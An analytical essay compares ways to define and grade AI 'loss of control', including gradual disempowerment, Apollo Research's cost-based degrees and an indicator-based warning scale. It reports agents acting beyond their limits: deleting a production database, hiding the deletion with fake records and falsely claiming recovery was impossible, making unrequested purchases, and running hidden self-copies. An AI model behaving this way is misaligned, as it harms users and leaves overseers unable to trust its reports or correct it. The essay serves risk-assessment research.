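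This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the story runs. The country in the table has no strikes, and its opposition gives up after one attempt. But Jedlička's examples are less reassuring than his general point. The Luddites lost, and screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. The argument for gradual disempowerment is that such needs disappear. Resistance would probably work best early, when people have the least reason to think they need it.

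Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries holding back on AI may end up poorer and weaker than those that don't, leaving the most power where people have the least influence. That might happen, but the warning assumes that a country can't keep strong human oversight and still get most of the economic benefit. Nobody yet knows how large that trade-off is.

### The missing point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues explain why human influence might decline, but they do not identify a point after which people could not regain it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* similarly observed that the wider literature described only "in broad strokes" how either active or passive loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

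*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that delegation to AI becomes permanent in steps. Institutions delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside AI. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, and without those skills they cannot contest decisions or reverse the delegation. The early steps are plausible, but the claim of permanence is too strong. A country that has forgotten how to run a tax office can train people again, perhaps within ten years, unless something prevents it.

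*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It scores human influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence), but a low score describes only the moment of assessment. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic means of restoring their influence and never will. The invented country would score low in 2046, but its disempowerment probably wouldn't be permanent, because a government willing to accept several very hard years could still reverse course. Outside pressure might remove that option, for example if a hostile neighbour would take advantage of those years. So might an automated police force that stops the opposition from organizing.

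No one has demonstrated a point of no return, so probabilities for this route are personal judgments. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50 percent chance that, after AGI arrived, humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Even a complete and accurate record of AI incidents would provide very little evidence for or against that figure.

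### Indicators in place of incident counts

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly. The table gives their main indicators, along with a reason why each group could mislead.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Why a change could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share as a separate category; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; unsupervised spending by AI | Labour's share can also fall because a few firms dominate their markets |
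| Culture | The proportion of popular content that people mostly create; how common and how deep human–AI relationships are | People may still direct what AI produces for them |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes | Laws were becoming more complex long before AI |

Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of feedback between areas, such as the use of AI in lobbying. They don't set a danger level for any of the indicators, and they list the thresholds as an open research question, along with how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

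The evidence so far is thin and mostly concerns early steps in the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the share of US workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Other studies found that employment fell among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same jobs. This looks much more like a difficult change in the labour market than the end of the economy's need for people, although one would expect junior hiring to fall first if firms had stopped investing in human skills.

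Evidence on oversight is a little more direct. The same report describes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both results are consistent with the example of the tax officials in 2031, who approve drafts in batches. Neither shows that the loss is permanent, and a 6 percent decline is far smaller than a complete loss of the ability to do the job.

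*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use language models. It distinguishes this from the form Kulveit and colleagues describe, which it considers more permanent, structural and pervasive, but suggests how the two may be linked. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone well before AI can work without people. If their output reflects values they would not otherwise hold, important work could drift while humans are still nominally doing it. This is still a hypothesis about how individual habits could add up.

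Most of the proposed indicators measure how much influence people have now. To test recoverability, governments could borrow a method from emergency planning. Once a year, a ministry could run one of its services without AI for a week and record how many cases the staff completed, how many they got wrong and how many people it had to bring out of retirement. In the invented country, a drill would have gone fairly well in 2031 and very badly in 2042. The results in between would have given parliament a warning that it could not have got from its incident register.

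## Graded scales that separate the two meanings

Two research groups have proposed graded scales for loss of control, on which a deleted database and a permanent catastrophe fall at different points. Apollo Research proposed three degrees in November 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed levels numbered from 0 to 5 in February 2026.

### Apollo's three degrees

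Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees, called Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. In their examples, a coding agent wiped a production database in 2025, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A Bounded Loss of Control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A Strict Loss of Control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

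The boundary between the first two degrees is $1.4 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues based it on the thresholds that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011 for calling a disaster a national-level event. Those thresholds were $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. An agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore cause only a Deviation, although the agencies would probably have called it a national-level event.

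The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no figure for it in the literature, so they drew that line for illustration.

### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues derived the degrees from a review of 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept the passages that explained in some detail how AI could bring about a particular outcome, whether as a story or as an argument. They found forty scenarios whose outcomes would count as loss of control under at least one of the four definitions in the EU's Code, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

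The last filter removed scenarios whose financial cost could not be estimated. The estimates came from published figures for similar disasters where possible, and from new rough calculations otherwise. This left 12 scenarios from only eight works.

Some of the prices were hard to estimate. In one scenario, an AI email assistant gradually makes a population anxious and quick to take offence. Stix and colleagues assumed that anxiety disorders would rise by one percentage point among American adults, and multiplied the 2.74 million extra patients by yearly medical costs of $2,305 each. For extinction, they averaged total world wealth, $487 trillion, with a $600 trillion estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000.

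They converted each price into a score with a formula that gives 0 for a loss of $1 and 100 for a loss of $550 trillion:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The denominator is about 14.74. For the $1.4 billion boundary, the numerator is about 9.15, so the score is 62. A $30 billion event scores 71. Because the scale is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. An event at the $1.4 billion boundary therefore gets more than half of extinction's score, even though its cost is less than 1/390,000 of the $550 trillion assigned to extinction.

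| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI steals billions and bribes people to approve its code | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes a population anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Long blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| A conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security system locks people out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
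| A pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an AI-run economy, causing decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| A pandemic kills between 25 and 35 percent of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Stix and colleagues write in a footnote that the plotted scenarios start at $30 billion, but the first two rows, from their own appendix, are well below that. This doesn't affect the classification, since $3 billion is above the $1.4 billion boundary. Eight scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict, and none fall in the Deviation band, which covers more than three-fifths of the scale.

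### The empty band

Stix and colleagues infer from the empty band that "loss of control" does not cover events that small, and so does not cover anything AI had done by the time they wrote. The graph is poor evidence for this because they selected works on the implications of future AI progress, and someone writing about the future of AI has little reason to describe an event as minor as a lost file. A review of incident databases would have filled the bottom of the graph and left the top empty. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the works they reviewed never use the term "loss of control", so the sample can't show how people use it.

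The results are also distorted by the exclusion of 28 of the 40 scenarios because their outcomes were too vague to cost. Extinction is unusually easy to cost, which Stix and colleagues say may have made it look more concrete than the other outcomes. The four extinction scenarios among the remaining 12 therefore don't show that a third of expert concern is about extinction.

Almost every recorded incident would fall in the band where Apollo found no scenarios. Even if the July breach of Hugging Face had cost $100 million, it would score 54. The verbal definition of a Deviation fits the breach less well, because Stix and colleagues describe Deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost, and OpenAI's first repairs worked for about a day.

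### One price for two axes

Apollo's graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. They did this because the scenarios rarely describe how long the harm would take to stop. They also cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more, and consider the two measures nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted.

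Duration is a reasonable guide to cost within one kind of disaster. It works badly across different kinds, as some invented events show.

| Event | Cost | Score on both axes | Degree by cost | Difficulty of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's hidden copies run up bills on rented servers | $50,000 | 32 | Deviation | Very high |
| Trading agents lose a fortune in ten minutes, and the exchange halts them | $50 billion | 73 | Bounded | Low |
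| AI permanently runs a society that keeps getting richer | No net loss | None | None | Impossible |

Measuring persistence separately would move the first two events off the diagonal, into corners of the graph that the definitions don't clearly cover. A Deviation lacks both severity and persistence, while a Bounded Loss of Control has a good deal of both. The hidden copies have only persistence. They score less than half as much as the trading loss, even though they matter more to anyone worried about civilizational risk.

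The third event shows a gap at the top of the scale. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain, but two of their four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment, by Dung and Carlsmith. Both philosophers mention extinction as a likely or prominent way for humanity to lose its power, so Stix and colleagues treated their arguments as extinction scenarios when estimating losses. Their formula can't assign a value to a future in which humanity survives in comfort without power, because it requires a loss. The invented country that came to depend on AI for its revenue, for example, might have had a growing economy every year from 2028 to 2046.

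The score also depends on the value assigned to a life. American regulators often use around $10 million, about 200 times Posner's figure. At that value, an accident that killed 55 million people would score 100, the same as extinction on Apollo's graph.

Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are approximate and that cost may not be the best measure. They suggest that others might rate the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1, or measure wellbeing. Either would improve the severity axis, and measuring wellbeing might capture some of what people lose when they lose power. Persistence would still need its own measure, and the simplest would be the time between the first attempt to stop a system and the end of the harm.

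Other classifications don't convert every harm to a common measure. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a tool that rates ten kinds of harm separately, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, without claiming that a given level of one equals the same level of another. Users don't have to decide how many leaked medical records are as bad as a death, but they may not be able to tell which of two incidents is worse.

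Gruetzemacher separates recoverability from severity. He divides the cases that people could reverse at extreme cost into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment. Three severity classes determine the response. Unlike Apollo's scheme, his covers disempowerment, but the responses don't suit it. For accidental cases in the lowest class he lists automated kill switches, but ministers in the invented country already had a working off switch and were afraid to use it.

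### The Institute for Security and Technology's levels

Apollo's degrees describe how bad an event is, while Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, mostly grade the strength and spread of the warning signs. They borrow a method from Cold War intelligence, in which analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watched for evidence of it. An item on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication.

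The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned while in use. The levels depend on where the indicators appear and how they combine.

| Level | Label | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline (white) | No indications in research, testing or products |
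| 1 | Low (green) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in products |
| 3 | High (orange) | Incidents form a consistent pattern across products or uses; two or more indicators occur together; or indications become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
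| 5 | Emergency (black) | Controls are fundamentally compromised, corrections fail and harm occurs at scale; or a system has autonomously pursued misaligned objectives, with effects cascading across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The level rises when evidence spreads from laboratories to products, when isolated cases become a pattern, and when several indicators appear together. Harm does not become a criterion until Level 4, which gives policymakers more time than a scale based on losses would. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the framework, Verma says the levels should help policymakers find the point at which to pause and intervene before the risk escalates.

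The two scales can give nearly opposite ratings to the same event. Stix and colleagues class the wiped database of 2025 as a Deviation, well below the threshold for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They count three indicators in this case, namely deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. Two together are enough for Level 3. Level 4 involves a third indicator, concealment, measurable harm and widespread incidents, and the case lacks only the last.

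Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't dispute Apollo's view of the damage, since they agree that the event was isolated and quickly contained. But they think a minor incident can reveal a pattern that leads to worse ones. Their reading depends on the agent's purpose. If the fake records were a clumsy attempt to repair the database, the case for scheming largely disappears and the level probably falls. Cost is a crude measure, but using it doesn't require knowing what the agent was trying to do.

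The top level has a more serious problem. Its two criteria are joined by "and/or", so an event needs to meet only one. In July, OpenAI's agents pursued objectives nobody had given them, and their attack ran across connected systems at several companies. Read literally, the scale puts that incident at Level 5, an emergency, although responders ended it within days and no government had to act. A permanent takeover of the world would also be Level 5. The scale therefore has no level reserved for civilizational-scale loss of control, and a headline that AI had reached the highest level of loss of control could be accurate after an event most people never noticed.

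The schema also includes a threshold beyond which people cannot restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". This comes closer to a test of recoverability, but destructive measures could include either wiping a rack of servers or cutting off a continent's electricity, and only the second would be extremely costly.

Gradual disempowerment could leave the level unchanged. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI gains influence over the economy and decisions, but all seven indicators concern the behaviour of AI systems, and none covers whether people have stopped checking. For example, the tax officials' approval of drafts in batches would not have moved the country above Level 0.

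Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators had appeared in both research and products, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their criteria. Because the criteria set no time limit on old evidence, those levels may be ruled out permanently. They also concede that future systems may fail in ways nobody has listed, that a dangerous system may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it at the highest levels.

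### Use by regulators and developers

The reporting rules in California and the EU's Code use neither scale, and both came before Apollo's paper. New York's final law came after both scales, but its reportable incidents largely follow California's. The US agencies' October practices leave severity thresholds to each organization. The Code comes closest to a graded rule because its reporting deadlines vary with the harm, though not with whether people have regained control.

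RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that in 2025 developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Both scales came after that finding, and researchers have taken them up faster than developers have. Bollinger and colleagues discuss both scales and adopt the idea of degrees, with time as a second dimension alongside severity, so that a slow build-up of dependence can count as loss of control, as a sudden event can.

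In a summary of their proposal, Stix and colleagues argue that laws should distinguish the three degrees because each calls for different obligations. They write that treating the degrees alike risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises. But a law based on their $1.4 billion threshold would have the same weakness as California's injury condition, because it would not cover a model that had escaped but not yet done any damage.

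*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on LessWrong, avoids this problem by letting a few kinds of event bypass its five-level harm scale. These events, which include the exfiltration of model weights and a developer's loss of control, trigger escalation at once. The stated reason is that there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the full danger. The rule would cover the escaped model on its first day. But without a careful definition of a developer's loss of control, it would also send an international body every case of a coding agent disobeying instructions.

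### Separate names or one graded term

A simpler remedy would be to use two terms. Small events could be called "control incidents", as the US agencies call them, and the civilizational outcome could be called "permanent disempowerment" or something similarly direct. Very few people surveyed about permanent disempowerment would give answers about deleted files. Stix and colleagues partly adopt this approach. They define three degrees but use "loss of control" only for the upper two.

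Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest another pair of names, loss of control *of* AI and loss of control *to* AI. In the first, a system gets around its safeguards. In the second, people gradually surrender their own power to make decisions. They draw a comparison with the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party while the system developed behaviour that nobody fully controlled. The distinction is useful, but it describes how control is lost, so each name could still cover both a small event and a permanent one. The names also differ only by a preposition, which few readers would notice.

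The best argument for keeping one term is that separate names might hide a connection between small incidents and catastrophes. Suppose a laboratory's security team handles "control incidents", and a different team assesses "catastrophic risk". A model copies itself to an outside server, and the security team deletes the copy and closes the case. The second team may never learn that it happened. Stix and colleagues write that some Deviations, which they don't count as loss of control, may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. They also warn that loss of control can happen gradually, which may make it difficult to pinpoint when people lost control, especially in advance.

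Responders also have to classify an event while it is still going on. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, nobody could have known whether the event would end as a nuisance or a disaster. Choosing between two names would force responders to guess, whereas a graded scale lets them start with a low grade and raise it as they learn more.

But a single graded term can suggest that small and large incidents are more closely related than anyone has shown. Small and large earthquakes come from much the same process, and seismologists can use the number of small ones to estimate how often large ones will occur. At the Texas City refinery, by contrast, minor injuries and the explosion had different causes. Nobody knows how far AI incidents resemble earthquakes in this respect. If one scale covers both deleted files and human extinction, readers may assume that the first leads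 to the second, which anyone forecasting catastrophe needs to justify.

Whether to name the event or grade it can depend on the task. Someone writing a survey or a statute knows which event they mean and can name it, while an emergency responder doesn't yet know which event is happening and needs a graded scale.

The nuclear industry uses one scale for both minor and severe events. The International Nuclear Event Scale, which dates from 1990, classes events with no safety significance as deviations (Level 0), those at Levels 1 to 3 as incidents, and those at Levels 4 to 7 as accidents. Assessors rate the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of layers of protection, and the worst rating decides the level. An event that releases no radiation can still reach Level 3 if almost every protection failed.

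An AI scale built this way could rate harm, persistence and the failure of safeguards separately, and publish all three ratings along with the highest. The $50,000 worth of hidden copies would then rate low for harm and high for persistence, and an official reading the entry would see that somebody still had to find the copies.
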